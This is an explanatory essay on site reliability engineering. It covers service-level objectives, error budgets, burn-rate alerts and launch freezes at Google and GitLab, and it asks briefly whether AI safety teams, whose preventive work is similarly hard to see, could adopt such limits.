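# Error budgets and service-level objectives: making reliability work visible, and whether AI safety work could use them

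## What reliability engineers do and why their work is hard to see

Site reliability engineering (SRE) is the practice of having software engineers run live online services, such as a search engine or an email system. Google started it in 2003, and many other internet companies have adopted it. The engineers who do this work are also called SREs. They watch a service for faults, work out how many machines it will need, control how new versions reach users, and take turns carrying a pager so that someone responds when the service breaks at night. They are supposed to spend the rest of their time, at Google at least half of their working hours, writing software that makes failures rarer or shorter.

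In the best-known part of the method, an SRE team and the product team it works with agree in advance on a number for how often the service may fail, and they slow or stop new releases when it fails more often than that. The number also gives colleagues evidence of work they would otherwise hardly notice. The work of people who make AI models safe is similarly hard to see, which raises the question of whether they could use the method too. The answer depends on the details of the method, which are easiest to understand in light of the dispute that SRE's founder wanted to settle.

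### The quarrel between launching and reliability

Traditionally, one group of people writes the software and another keeps it running. Companies judge the developers on what they launch and the operations team on the absence of failures. Each standard is sensible on its own, but they conflict because launches cause many of the failures. Ben Treynor Sloss, the Google vice president who founded site reliability engineering (SRE), reported in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Google's 2016 book on SRE, that changes to a live system cause roughly 70% of outages. An operations team therefore has good reason to resist any change.

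Neither side can say so openly. Instead, according to Treynor Sloss, operations sets up launch reviews, and the checklist grows until it covers every problem that ever caused an outage, whether or not the checks are useful. Developers respond by calling fewer changes "launches". They switch on dormant code by changing a setting, add a selected change to a version already in use, or split up the product so that the review covers fewer of its features. Melissa Binde, a director of SRE for Google's storage systems, told much the same story in a 2016 talk, summarized in High Scalability's *How Does Google do Planet-Scale Engineering for a Planet-Scale Infrastructure?* In her version, the developers' trick is to call an early release a "beta", and the fighting itself leads to more outages.

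Differences in knowledge make this worse. Google's *Embracing Risk* explains that developers know how much effort went into their code, while SREs know how the service behaves once real users arrive. Treynor Sloss told his colleague Murphy in the interview *In Conversation* that SREs generally don't know how risky a new feature is, how much testing it had or who built it, and that guessing would be no use. So an SRE who objects to a launch often cannot show that it is dangerous, and cannot easily check a developer's claim that it is safe. Most teams reach some informal balance, but Google concedes that one can rarely prove the balance is right rather than a result of who negotiates better.

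Nearly all of this comes from people at Google describing a problem they believe they solved, and the conflict between development and operations teams is probably a bit stylised. The incentives behind it are easy to recognise, though.

### How SRE began

Treynor Sloss joined Google in 2003 and took charge of a "Production Team" of seven engineers. He had only worked in software engineering, so he ran the
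team as a software engineering group. He describes site reliability engineering (SRE) as the result of asking a software engineer to design operations.

When people run a service by hand, twice the traffic means roughly twice the work, so the company has to keep hiring as traffic grows. To avoid this, Treynor Sloss wanted people who would get bored with manual work and could write programs to replace it. By his account, 50–60% of SREs came through Google's standard hiring process for software engineers. The others fell slightly short of that standard but had knowledge most software engineers lack, typically of Unix internals or computer networking.

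The group grew quickly anyway, because Google was growing quickly too. USENIX's *Program* (2014), the schedule of the first SREcon conference, gave its size as more than 1,200 software engineers. The usual figure for 2016 is a vaguer "more than 1,000".

### The basic terms

SREs have their own vocabulary, which one example can illustrate. Suppose a photo-sharing site receives 3 million requests every four weeks.

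A *service-level indicator* (SLI) is the measured number of good events divided by the total number of events. If the site answers 2,998,200 of its 3 million requests correctly, its SLI is 99.94%. Google's *Implementing SLOs* recommends this form. The older definition in Google's *Service Level Objectives* is broader and includes any carefully defined measure of service, such as average response time.

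A *service-level objective* (SLO) is a target for an indicator over a stated period. For the photo site, it might be 99.9% of requests answered correctly over four weeks.

A *service-level agreement* (SLA) is a contract with users that attaches consequences to such a target, for example a 10% refund if the site falls below 99.5% in a month. People often confuse SLAs with SLOs. Google suggests asking what happens if the service misses the target. If there is no explicit consequence, it is almost certainly an SLO. But a company can also attach internal consequences to an SLO, and the method depends on them. The difference is that under an SLA, the company owes the consequence to its users.

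The *error budget* is the amount of failure the service may have in the period, or one minus the SLO. At 99.9%, the photo site may fail 3,000 of its 3 million requests, so a single outage that causes 1,500 failures uses half the budget. Exceeding the budget can lead to a *launch freeze*, a halt to new releases apart from urgent fixes.

The argument for permitting some failure is that users reach a service through phones and networks that fail more often than it does. Google measured the typical background error rate of internet providers at between 0.01% and 1%, so a user would struggle to notice a service's error rate falling below that range. Improving reliability can also be very expensive, with one step up sometimes costing a hundred times as much as the step before.

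SREs also express the budget as time. Twenty-eight days contain 28 × 24 × 60 = 40,320 minutes, and 0.1% of that is 40.3 minutes. A service with a 99.9% target can therefore be completely down for 40.3 minutes in four weeks and still meet it. Each further nine in the target divides the allowance by ten:

| Target | Total downtime allowed in 28 days |
|---|---|
| 99% | 6 hours 43 minutes |
| 99.9% | 40.3 minutes |
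| 99.99% | 4.0 minutes |
| 99.999% | 24 seconds |

Treynor Sloss told Murphy that a person typically needs at least two minutes to respond to a fault. At 99.99%, a total outage therefore uses up half the four-week budget before anyone starts work, and at 99.999% the software has to repair itself. If traffic is steady and only one request in ten fails, the 99.9% budget lasts ten times as long as in a total outage, or 6 hours 43 minutes. Google mostly counts failed requests rather than minutes of downtime, because a service that runs in many parts of the world is nearly always up somewhere.

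Where engineers measure also matters, because the same site in the same month could meet its target by one method and miss it by another. Suppose the photo site promises that its home page will load within a tenth of a second. Engineers can take the figure from the server's log, but the log has no entry for a request that never arrived. They can run test programs that load the page as a user would, which catches those lost requests but may miss a fault that affects only some users. Or they can put measuring code into the page itself, which comes closest to real experience but requires another system to collect the results. These three options come from Google.

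*Toil* is manual, repetitive work that a machine could do. It leaves no lasting improvement and grows with the service. Restarting the same stuck server by hand every Monday is toil. Google's *Eliminating Toil* classes clearing out a messy set of alerts as grungy work rather than toil, because the service is better afterwards. The chapter also warns engineers that "you can't make a career out of grunge" if they do too much dull work.

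A *blameless postmortem* is a written account of a failure that explains it through systems and information instead of blaming individuals. For example, it would record that the release tool accepted a file with a missing line, without dwelling on the carelessness of whoever sent it. Google's *Postmortem Culture* describes the underlying assumption that everyone involved meant well and acted correctly on the information they had. Postmortems avoid blame because people who expect punishment keep quiet about problems.

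### Why prevention earns little credit

A failure that reliability engineers prevent leaves no record, so the better they are at their job, the less there is to see. For example, one engineer might notice that a disk will fill up in three weeks and fix it on a quiet afternoon, leaving only a closed ticket. Another engineer with a similar system might miss the problem and spend the night restoring the service after the disk fills. By morning she has a trail of alerts, a postmortem to write and a lot of grateful colleagues.

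A promotion committee might compare this engineer with a developer who launched a feature. The developer can show a launch date, a count of users and perhaps a revenue figure. To credit the engineer equally, the committee would have to believe that an outage would have happened without his work, and estimate how bad it would have been.

The problem is much older than SRE. The title of Repenning and Sterman (2001), *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, comes from an engineer at a car company. Repenning and Sterman had spent a decade on more than a dozen case studies of firms trying to improve how they worked, in industries from semiconductors to oil. They argue that the problem arises mainly because time spent on improvement takes months or years to pay off, while cutting that time raises output at once.

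Repenning and Sterman give the example of a manager who pressures workers to put in six more productive hours each per week. The workers gain two hours by cutting breaks and web-surfing, and the other four by dropping training and process improvement, which the manager cannot see. He sees a gain of six hours and concludes that toughness works, overestimating its real effect threefold. When quality slips much later, he is unlikely to connect it with his own decision. The firm then needs more last-minute rescues, and it rewards and promotes the rescuers, who go on to favor people like themselves. One project leader admitted to the researchers that he had been promoted this way.

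Their evidence is mostly interviews and company records, plus a simulation model, and the firms they describe mostly made physical products. It makes the mechanism believable but doesn't show how many promotions depend on it. The blogger josvisser, in *unhappy the team that needs heroes*, complains of the same habit among on-call software engineers, who are praised as heroes for saving the day but not for the "boring" work that prevents trouble.

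Counting failures only partly makes reliability work visible. A quarter without outages might reflect excellent engineering, luck, or a team so cautious that it launched nothing. Postmortems don't cover the failures that somebody prevented, because engineers write them only after something fails. Google's engineers have been looking for ways to work earlier, and *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes a chapter on anticipating incidents. The chapter opens with a day in 2019 when people searching Google Maps for places in Japan mostly could not find them.

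Still, an error budget gives engineers a way to measure prevention. Google recommends comparing reliability projects by their estimated effect on the budget. Suppose the photo site has one bad release every four weeks, and engineers take 30 minutes to undo it by hand while the site is down. That uses 74% of the 40.3-minute allowance. An SRE who automates the job and cuts it to five minutes reduces that to 12%, and can put both figures in a promotion case. Bad releases happen often enough for engineers to measure the downtime before and after the change, but nobody has those figures for a disaster that might happen once in thirty years.

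Safety teams at AI companies test models for dangerous abilities before release, train them to refuse harmful requests, and build the filters and monitoring that catch misuse afterwards. When they succeed, they prevent some harm that nobody can point to, while the colleagues who built the model have a launch to show. Some of the harms that worry safety teams most have never happened, so their work is more like preventing a disaster that occurs once in thirty years than preventing a bad release that occurs every month.

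### Five questions to ask of any such limit

Organisations set limits on failure or risk in very different ways, and five questions cover the differences that matter for AI.

1. What counts as a failure, and how often does it happen? A busy website fails thousands of requests a month, enough to measure a trend.
2. Who measures it? The people who run a service may also choose the measurement, and the choice can decide whether they meet the target.
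3. Who sets the limit? Treynor Sloss regarded this as a question for the business, which has to judge what users will put up with. It is less obvious who should answer it when the people at risk are not customers.
4. What follows when a team passes the limit? It could be a halt to launches, or a discussion, or nothing.
5. Who gets credit? A limit can protect users perfectly well and still do nothing for the career of the person who kept the service inside it.

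## Google's error budget and the power to stop launches

A product team at Google and its SREs usually agree on an error budget for one quarter at a time. In Google's procedure, product managers choose the SLO and a monitoring system measures how the service performs. The remaining budget is the difference between the measured performance and the SLO. Developers can release new versions while any budget remains. Google calls the monitoring system a neutral third party, although someone still has to decide what it measures.

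Google's example is a service that must answer 99.999% of its queries over the quarter, which leaves an error budget of 0.001%. A fault that causes 0.0002% of the quarter's expected queries to fail therefore uses 20% of the budget. If the service expects a billion queries, the budget allows 10,000 failures, and this fault uses 2,000 of them.

Developers can spend the rest as they like. Treynor Sloss told Murphy that ideally they would spend all of it on the risks of launching quickly. Needless errors waste budget that could have gone on launches, so even developers who care only about features have a reason to fix them. They also have a reason to try a new version on 1% of users first, because a bad version then uses about a hundredth as much of the budget. With a budget, developers and SREs mainly have to agree on the target, rather than argue separately about how much to test, how often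 to release, and how long to try a new version on a small group of users before everyone gets it.

An outage uses up the budget even if the developers didn't cause it. If a data center fails, for example, they may have to make fewer releases for the rest of the quarter. Google reasons that everyone on the team shares responsibility for keeping the service up.

This works only if people accept the target beforehand. In Google's account, product managers have to agree that performance below the target hurts users enough to justify spending engineers' time on it. Developers have to agree to reduce the risk to users once the error budget runs out, and SREs have to believe they can meet the target without exhausting themselves. The three groups then write down what will happen when the service exceeds its error budget. Google warns that without that commitment, the SLO is only another reporting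 metric.

### A written policy for a mobile game

*The Site Reliability Workbook*, Google's 2018 companion to its first SRE book, includes a model policy, *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018). It covers an example service that lets phone users play a game with each other. The service's developers release new server code every day and a new version of the app every week.

The team counts failed requests over the preceding four weeks. If the game received a million requests in that time and has a 99.9% target, it may fail 1,000 of them. Releases go ahead as usual unless failures exceed that number, in which case the team halts all changes and releases until the game is back within its SLO. The only exceptions are security fixes and "P0" issues, Google's label for problems so serious that everyone stops other work to deal with them.

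The freeze applies whatever the cause, but the cause decides what the developers do in the meantime. They must work on reliability in any of these cases:

- A bug in their code or a mistake in their procedures used up the budget.
- A postmortem shows how the game could cope better when another service it relies on fails.
- The monitoring missed some failures that would have put the game over budget.

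The team may keep working on features if the trouble came from a company-wide network problem, or from another team's service and that team has frozen its own releases to fix it. It may also continue if the errors were outside the scope of the SLO, such as those from a load test, or if the monitoring counted errors that affected no users. The rule about missed failures is sensible, since a team could otherwise avoid a freeze by measuring badly.

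Some obligations begin well before a freeze. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the four-week budget, the team must write a postmortem with at least one P0 task that addresses the root cause. For the game, that threshold is 200 failed requests, or about eight minutes of total outage if traffic is steady. If one type of outage uses more than 20% of a quarter's budget, the team must put a P0 item about it in the next quarter's plan. Thurgood notes that quarterly plans at Google are public and that teams have to answer for them. The planning rule probably makes reliability work more visible than the freeze does, because the repair appears in a plan alongside the features.

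If people disagree about the calculation or about what to do, the chief technology officer decides. Thurgood says the policy is not a punishment. He calls halting change undesirable and describes the policy as permission to focus on reliability when the data show a need for it.

The choice of a rolling four-week period affects how long an outage can hold up releases. *Good housekeeping for error budgets* (Hilton, Warner and Bramley, 2018) compares a rolling period with a calendar month. Under a calendar rule, an outage on the 1st can freeze releases for the whole month, while the same outage on the 28th may change nothing because the next release falls in the new month anyway. Under a rolling rule, old failures drop out of the total one day at a time. If a service is 20 minutes over its 30-day budget, and it failed for 15 minutes on the oldest day in the window and five on the next, the team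 has to wait two days. Hilton and colleagues would in practice wait longer, until the service had 20% of its budget available.

### Burn rate

A four-week total changes too slowly to tell an engineer when to get out of bed. For that, SREs use the *burn rate*, which is how fast a service is using its budget compared with the pace that would use it up exactly at the end of the period. The examples in Google's *Alerting on SLOs* have a 99.9% target over 30 days:

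| Burn rate | Share of requests failing | How long the 30-day budget lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 30 days |
| 2 | 0.2% | 15 days |
| 14.4 | 1.44% | 50 hours |
| 1,000 | 100% | 43 minutes |

A 30-day error budget covers 720 hours, so the share of it that a fault uses is the fault's burn rate times its length in hours, divided by 720. A burn rate of 14.4 for one hour uses 14.4 ÷ 720, or 2%, of the budget. Google suggests paging someone at that point, or when a service uses 5% in six hours, which is a burn rate of 6. A service that uses 10% in three days has a burn rate of 1, and an engineer can deal with that during working hours.

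Simpler rules work badly. An alarm that goes off whenever errors reach 0.1% over ten minutes could go off 144 times a day while the service still met its SLO. A single one-hour alarm set at a burn rate of 36 would never go off at a rate of 35, even though that rate uses up the whole month's budget in 20.5 hours. Google therefore combines several burn rates and periods. It also adds a second, shorter check, for example over the last five minutes, so that the alarm stops soon after the errors do.

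All of this assumes plenty of traffic. A service that gets ten requests an hour receives 7,200 in 30 days, and a 99.9% target allows only seven of them to fail. One failed request uses 13.9% of the budget and produces a burn rate of 100 for that hour. Google suggests sending artificial requests, pooling several small services or lowering the target. The first two can hide real problems, since artificial requests may succeed while real ones fail, and a pool may look healthy when one service in it is completely down.

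A 99.999% target allows only 26 seconds of total outage in 30 days. Many monitoring systems take readings less often than every 26 seconds, so no alarm can protect such a target. Google instead tries to make a total outage very unlikely, for example by giving a new version to only 1% of users. If that version fails completely, the error budget lasts 43 minutes.

### Why the target is not 100%

Treynor Sloss started from the view that 100% is the wrong reliability target for almost everything. Google argues that users would not notice the difference between 100% and slightly less, and that a team that insisted on perfection could never risk updating its service. Failures would happen anyway, and the engineers would only have time to react to them.

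Google also compares the cost of adding another nine to a service's reliability target with the revenue it would save. In its example, a service earns $1 million and every request is worth the same. Raising the target from 99.9% to 99.99% saves another 0.09% of requests, which are worth $1,000,000 × 0.0009 = $900. The company should make the improvement if it costs less than that.

Google's advertising business can do this fairly directly, because it can translate failed requests into lost revenue. For most services the estimate is much rougher, because a failed request costs the company nothing if the user tries again and gets an answer, but far more than the revenue from one request if the user moves to a competitor.

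The drawbacks are easier to see, and some of them fall on staff. Alex Hidalgo, who wrote the book *Implementing Service Level Objectives*, discussed this on SE Radio with an interviewer who had once worked under a rule that gave engineers 20 minutes to respond to a page at night. With a 99.9% target, taking the full 20 minutes uses almost half the month's allowed downtime before anyone has looked at the fault. Hidalgo concluded that a company with such a rule needs engineers in at least two parts of the world, so that someone is always at work. He has found that executives often ask for more nines until they see them written as minutes of allowed downtime.

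Some failed requests also do more harm than others. In Google's example of a contacts app, users are annoyed if profile pictures sometimes fail to load. But if the app shows one user's private contacts to another, Google thinks it would be right to take the whole service down during the repair. An error budget based on availability would count that shutdown as a failure, although it is the safer choice. Some failures are so bad that no budget for them is acceptable. Treynor Sloss exempts pacemakers from his rule, and Google also exempts antilock brakes.

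Not everyone has accepted the argument. *SLO Adoption and Usage in Site Reliability Engineering* (McCoy and Forsgren, 2020) reports a survey of 572 industry professionals, conducted for Google and the publisher O'Reilly. Among those who used SLOs, 12% said their strictest target was 100%.

### The planned outages of Chubby

Google treats a reliability target as both a minimum and a maximum. A team that beats its target by a wide margin has probably passed up launches or spent money on reliability that nobody needed. The team can also mislead the people who depend on the service, because they plan around the reliability they get rather than what the team promised.

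This happened with Chubby, a system inside Google that other programs rely on. Burrows (2006), in *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems*, describes Chubby as storing small amounts of data reliably and providing locks, which let programs on many machines agree that only one of them may do a certain thing at a time. The global version of Chubby failed so rarely that other teams began to write software as though it never would. When it did fail, their services failed too, often in ways that users could see.

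Google responded by introducing planned outages. If real failures have not brought the global Chubby service below its target in a given quarter, the SREs take it down on purpose. A team that depends on it too heavily finds out soon afterwards, instead of years later in an emergency. The SREs are in effect using leftover error budget to find weaknesses in other people's services. They can do this because a short Chubby outage is a nuisance, and everyone recovers from it.

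### How often launches stop

According to Treynor Sloss, Google very rarely has to freeze launches. He told Murphy that SRE "measures and enforces" but doesn't assess or judge what developers do. As long as the service is above its SLO, he takes this as evidence that the developers are judging risks well, and they can launch whatever they want. Once the budget is gone, the SREs freeze launches until the service recovers its budget, without trying to work out who tested too little.

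He had not expected the developers to start policing each other. A large service at Google often has many small development teams that share one error budget. A developer with a launch planned for next week does not want another team's badly tested feature to block it, so she asks the manager over both teams to have that feature tested more. She and the manager are also likely to know more about the risky feature than an SRE.

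Freezes may be rare because the threat of them works. But they would also be rare if teams set easy targets or found reasons not to apply the rule, and Treynor Sloss gives no figures to help distinguish these explanations. He also invented the system, so one would expect him to speak well of it.

### Twenty days to a freeze

Tipton and Bramley (2018), in *Applying the Escalation Policy*, use invented faults to show when a team would stop releases. Their service has a 99.9% target and normally fails 0.05% of requests, so everyday errors already take half the budget. The response has four levels. First, automatic alerts warn the SREs that the SLO is at risk. Second, the SREs ask the developers for help. Third, if the 30-day budget runs out and nobody has found the cause, the SREs block releases. Fourth, if the 90-day budget runs out too, they ask senior executives for more engineering time.

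In one case, a new fault raises the error rate to 0.15%, one and a half times what the target allows. The SRE on call gets a ticket around day 5, when the service has used up a week's budget, and brings in the developers around day 7. They notice that the processors are working harder and suspect slow code. Some improvements reach users on day 16 but make no difference. By then the team can't easily go back to the old version, because that would mean undoing two weeks of daily releases.

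On day 20 the 30-day budget runs out (30 ÷ 1.5 = 20), and the SREs stop releases. Two developers and an SRE work on the fault as their first priority. They make the service noticeably faster, but the errors continue. On day 60 the 90-day budget runs out too, and the SREs go to the executives. The developers then look much deeper, find problems in the architecture and rewrite some features. The error rate returns to normal, and the blocked features go out in batches.

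These dates assume the budget was full when the fault began. A strict rolling window would also count the everyday errors from the weeks before, so the 30-day budget would run out on day 15.

A far more severe fault might not stop releases. In another case, half of all requests fail for an hour because another team released a bad version of something the service depends on. That uses about 70% of the 30-day budget, and everyday errors push the service over the limit. But the other team has found and undone its mistake, so releases continue if the SREs think a repeat is unlikely. If nobody could find the cause, the SREs would pause feature releases after a week and might keep them paused until the outage dropped out of the 30-day window.

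The users had the same bad hour either way. Tipton and Bramley say that their policy favours fast development, and that blocking releases solely because the 30-day budget is gone would go against it. Under Thurgood's policy, the game team would have frozen releases in both cases. So even in Google's own published examples, running out of budget does not always stop launches.

### The costs of a freeze

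If developers keep building features during a release freeze, the changes pile up and reach users all at once, which can cause an outage. Hilton and colleagues have seen this at Google after freezes around Black Friday and New Year, and they expect unusually many failures in the following week.

They reply that developers should spend the freeze on reliability, and that a team should treat a freeze as a last resort. They suggest trying milder measures first. A team that normally gives 5% of its time to reliability could raise that to 50% while it is over budget. It could pay for spare capacity, if a shortage is part of the problem. Or it could appoint one person to study the failures and recommend repairs, provided the company has promised in advance to give those repairs priority.

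Hidalgo objects more broadly that Google's first SRE book gives only one real option for using an error budget, deciding whether to ship features. He asks what a freeze would mean for a team that runs network hardware or other people's software. He also doubts that stopping a team's own releases would help if a supplier's failure had used up the whole budget. He would rather use the budget to ask what is going on. This might lead one engineer to change her plans for the next two weeks, or the whole company to change its plans for a quarter.

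Google partly agrees. A footnote in its first book calls the simple rule "bang/bang" control, the engineering term for a controller that is either fully on or fully off, like a basic thermostat. The book recommends subtler responses, such as slowing releases when the budget is nearly gone.

Hidalgo is surely right that one response cannot suit every failure. But Treynor Sloss valued not having to win an argument after an outage, and Hidalgo's approach gives that up. If an empty budget only starts a discussion, the result may again depend on who negotiates better. A policy like Thurgood's, which sorts causes in advance, seems a reasonable compromise.

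### Small failures and large ones

Another objection is that error budgets direct attention to the wrong failures. In *Error budgets and the legacy of Herbert Heinrich* (Surfing Complexity, 2021), a software engineer compares error budgets with the work of Heinrich, who studied workplace accidents for an American insurance company. Heinrich reported in 1931 that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. Many people took this to mean that preventing small accidents would also prevent large ones.

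Later research contradicted him. The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had gone six years without injuries or incidents before it exploded in 2010. One study found that airlines with more nonfatal incidents had a lower risk of passenger deaths. The engineer thinks error budgets implicitly rest on Heinrich's assumption. Near misses do not affect the measured error rate, and a major outage overwhelms it, so the budget mostly gives information about minor incidents. He prefers to follow up clues such as a near miss or a worried remark in a chat channel.

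None of his counterexamples comes from software, so they don't show that fixing small software faults fails to prevent large outages. The point about what the budget can measure still holds, and a calculation in the Workbook illustrates it. Google imagines a company whose bad releases each use about 13% of a four-week budget and happen two or three times a year. Its only database server failure in five years used 65%. Averaged over time, the releases use at least twice as much of the budget, and Google concludes that the company should fix them first. That is sensible if the next server failure resembles the last one, but the company has seen only one and can't tell from its budget figures whether the next might permanently destroy the data.

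The same engineer's smaller objection is that some teams don't need an error budget. Developers who run their own code and can choose to work on robustness already know what keeps breaking, because the failures wake them up. Such a team also has no separate operations group, so there is no conflict between developers and operations for a budget to resolve.

### Who can say no

Google concedes that developers police themselves only if the SREs have the authority to stop launches. Treynor Sloss told Murphy that this authority is well established at Google. He thinks other companies can create it by agreeing on the target first. If the service falls below the target, the SREs can point out that the developers themselves said users needed that level of service. He calls the resulting wait to launch "a physics problem", meaning that it can't be negotiated.

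In practice, teams can usually still negotiate, starting with the target. Google allows a team that is struggling to launch features to loosen its SLO, which makes the budget bigger. *Understanding error budget overspend* (Hilton, Warner and Bramley, 2018) explains when this is reasonable. Suppose a service with a monthly budget of 43 minutes keeps using 50 to 60. If the company's data show that overspending by half costs it only 1% of its revenue from customers, it might prefer to lower its target to 99.5% rather than do a lot of expensive engineering. That would allow 216 minutes a month, about four times what the service was using. Hilton and colleagues also warn against raising the budget by half every period on the grounds that users don't really care, and they want teams to write down the data behind each target.

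A company can also keep the target and override the freeze. Hilton and colleagues suggest giving product managers a "silver bullet", the right to release a feature anyway, for instance when it has to be ready for a big conference. They would make this right rare and burdensome to use, and count each use as a failure that requires a postmortem. When software is for the company's own employees, executives may keep releasing while the service is over budget because they think new versions are worth the inconvenience.

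It is hard to know how often companies outside Google stop launches. In McCoy and Forsgren's survey, 46% of respondents used SLOs, and 90% of those took some action when they missed one. The most common answer, at 73%, was a non-disciplinary internal action, which could mean either a launch freeze or a meeting.

Google's guidance is also less strict than the comparison to physics suggests. Under Thurgood's policy, a dispute about what to do goes to the CTO, who can settle it that day. But when a team has spent its budget and can't agree that the policy should apply, the Workbook's general advice is to get the policy approved again. Anyone who wants to launch during a freeze could use that to reopen the whole agreement.

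## GitLab's monthly budget for each product group

GitLab sells a platform on which programmers store, review and release code, and it runs a hosted version at GitLab.com. Much of the company's staff handbook is public, including its error budget rules in *Engineering Error Budgets*. *Engineering Error Budgets* quotes Google's claim that an error budget takes the politics out of negotiations, and says GitLab is still working towards this.

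GitLab divides its product among "stage groups", teams that each own certain features. The standard target for a group is that 99.95% of its operations go well over 28 days. That leaves a budget of 0.05% of 40,320 minutes, or 20.16 minutes, which GitLab rounds to 20. The budget doesn't depend on the size of the team or on how many features it owns or how complicated they are. GitLab's infrastructure department sets the target, whereas product managers choose it at Google. GitLab's product managers are usually responsible for staying within the budget.

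### How GitLab assigns failures

Each request to GitLab.com goes to an endpoint, such as the one that opens a list of comments, and every endpoint is labeled with the feature it belongs to. According to GitLab's *Engineering Error Budgets for Stage Groups*, the system logs the endpoint, the feature it belonged to at the time, how long the response took and whether the request succeeded. A request counts as failed if the server returns an error code in the 500s, which indicates a server fault. By default, it counts as slow if it takes more than five seconds. GitLab's *Observability for stage groups* lists separate limits of ten seconds for urgent background jobs and five minutes for other background jobs.

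To get a group's score, GitLab adds the number of operations that were fast enough to the number that had no error, then divides by the total number of speed and error checks. Suppose a group handles a million requests in 28 days, of which 400 fail and another 600 succeed slowly. The system checks all million requests for errors and the 999,600 successful ones for speed, for a total of 1,999,600 checks. The 1,000 problems it finds are 0.05% of that total, which uses up the group's budget.

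Nearly every request goes through two checks, so a group can give a bad response to about one request in a thousand and stay within budget, which is twice the rate a 99.95% target suggests. For the same reason, budget minutes differ from clock minutes. If traffic is steady, a feature that is completely down for 40 minutes uses about 20 minutes of its group's budget.

When a shared system such as a database breaks, requests to many features fail at once, and each group's failed requests count against its own budget. GitLab expects short incidents of this kind to be mostly negligible over 28 days, and allows manual corrections when they aren't. But by its formula, an hour-long total outage of the database would count as about 30 minutes against every group that depends on it, one and a half times the budget. If more than five groups with a reasonable amount of traffic exceed their budgets in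 the same month, one infrastructure team looks for a common cause before the results go out, so that the groups don't all investigate the same fault.

Groups also have some control over the measurement. GitLab raised its default response-time limit to five seconds because the old limit did not suit every endpoint, and it now lets groups set their own limits. Separate limits make sense because people will wait longer for a large export than for a page to load, but they also let a group improve its score by raising its limit. Engineers can log errors for their own use without affecting the budget, so the budget gives them no reason to stop logging.

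### Which repair to do first

Each group has a dashboard that ranks the sources of its failures by number. The handbook explains how to use the ranking with two invented examples, each of which compares two endpoints:

| Example | Endpoint | Requests | Slow requests | Share fast enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| 1 | B | 99,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 2 | A | 100,000 | 30 | 99.97% |
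| 2 | B | 25,000 | 30 | 99.88% |

In the first example, GitLab advises starting with endpoint B because it produces 9,000 of the group's 9,500 slow requests. Endpoint A looks much worse, since half of its requests are slow, but fixing it completely would raise the group's share of fast requests only from 90.5% to 91%. Fixing B completely would raise it to 99.5%.

In the second example, both endpoints have 30 slow requests, so fixing either one would save the same amount of budget. GitLab again prefers B, this time because A is already above 99.95% and further work on it could be premature. Together, the two endpoints are at 99.952%, so on speed alone the group would narrowly meet its target without fixing either one.

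A product manager who has never seen the code can follow this arithmetic, so an engineer can use it to ask for time to make a repair. Its weakness is that it counts every slow request the same. The 500 slow requests at endpoint A might have come from people trying to restore deleted work, and a group that followed the ranking would leave them waiting while a busier endpoint was broken.

### What follows an overspend

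GitLab reports the results on the 4th of each month in internal chat channels for product managers, engineering managers and developers. Software generates the report and someone edits it by hand before sending it out, according to *Error Budgets*, a page by the team that maintains the system. GitLab expects each group to review the report and comment on any overspend.

A group that used 20 minutes or less only has to understand where the minutes went. A group that used more has to commit to reliability improvements, and "feature development is secondary" until it recovers. A feature that is over budget for three months in a row goes on the agenda of a management meeting, and GitLab may restrict feature development further. These rules cover every group with more than 0.01% of the site's traffic.

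Under Google's example policy, the mobile game team has to stop releasing as soon as it is over budget, but a GitLab group can keep releasing. Suppose a group spends 60 minutes in each of January, February and March. From early February, it should put features second, though the rules don't specify how much of its time that means. The three-month rule doesn't apply until April, and its restrictions are optional. If the group had recovered in March, the count would have started again.

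This is close to what Hidalgo wanted, since an overspend changes priorities and starts a discussion. It also shares his approach's weakness, because a persuasive product manager can probably get a lot of features built while they are officially secondary. Developers at Google who share one budget have a reason to worry about each other's testing. That reason is weaker at GitLab, where one group's bad release normally doesn't affect the other groups' budgets, but separate budgets also leave less room to argue about which group overspent.

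The early results were poor. Nienaber proposed the scheme in *Introducing error budgets for stage groups* (March 2021). GitLab's *FY22-Q2 KR*, a record of company goals for the second quarter of its 2022 fiscal year, includes the aim of product groups reaching 99.95% by the end of the quarter. GitLab scored itself 21% on that aim. The budgets were new, and GitLab had not yet relaxed the speed limit, so some of the shortfall may have come from how it measured the groups.

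### Exceptions and the group with 85 minutes

A group that expects to keep exceeding its error budget can ask for an exception by proposing an edit to the handbook page that adds the group to a public table. The exception needs approval from a director of product or someone more senior, who confirms the business need, and from a senior infrastructure manager or someone more senior, who confirms that it will not harm GitLab.com. The group has to explain what is using its budget, show that it has worked out what the fix involves, and set a date for reviewing the exception.

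GitLab accepts three reasons:

- The group has planned and funded a repair, but it will take longer than one monthly release.
- The group has planned a repair and is still trying to get the money for it.
- The group temporarily has a more important business goal, and its work does not directly affect the reliability of GitLab.com.

The second reason is surprising, because an overspent budget ought to help a group get money for repairs, and an exception takes away some of the pressure to fund them. But the exception also lists the unfunded repair, with a deadline, on a page any executive can see.

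The table has one entry, a group called Runtime: Organizations, with a target of 99.79%. That gives it a budget of about 85 minutes in 28 days, more than four times the standard. GitLab says the group needs to concentrate on long-term work to help GitLab.com grow, and that some changes have to wait for the next version of the interface other programs use. The target was due for review on 30 April 2026, or earlier if the group's share of traffic went above 5%. The traffic condition limits the effect on the whole site, because at 5% of traffic, a group that used all 85 minutes would account for roughly a fifth of the failures that a 99.95% target allows the site.

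GitLab's exception can last for months, whereas Hilton and colleagues' "silver bullet" covers a single release. It also takes less effort, but two departments have to sign it and everyone can read it. That balance seems fair for a scheme that doesn't freeze releases.

### Who gets credit for a quiet month

The Runtime: Organizations group also shows a problem with using the budget to judge people. The group is spending more of its budget now partly so that it can work on the site's ability to handle growth, which should prevent failures later. The monthly report counts the current failures but not the ones this work should prevent, so a reader would have to check the exceptions table to learn what the group was doing.

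Good scores are also hard to judge, because gaps in a group's monitoring can produce them. GitLab seems to have worried about this, since its *Feature Category Summary for Error Budgets* listed a task to define a process for investigating groups with "suspiciously high availability".

Credit for some prevention also goes to the wrong group. An infrastructure engineer who stops the main database from failing saves budget minutes for every group that uses it. Those groups' scores in the report are slightly better as a result, but her contribution isn't visible in them.

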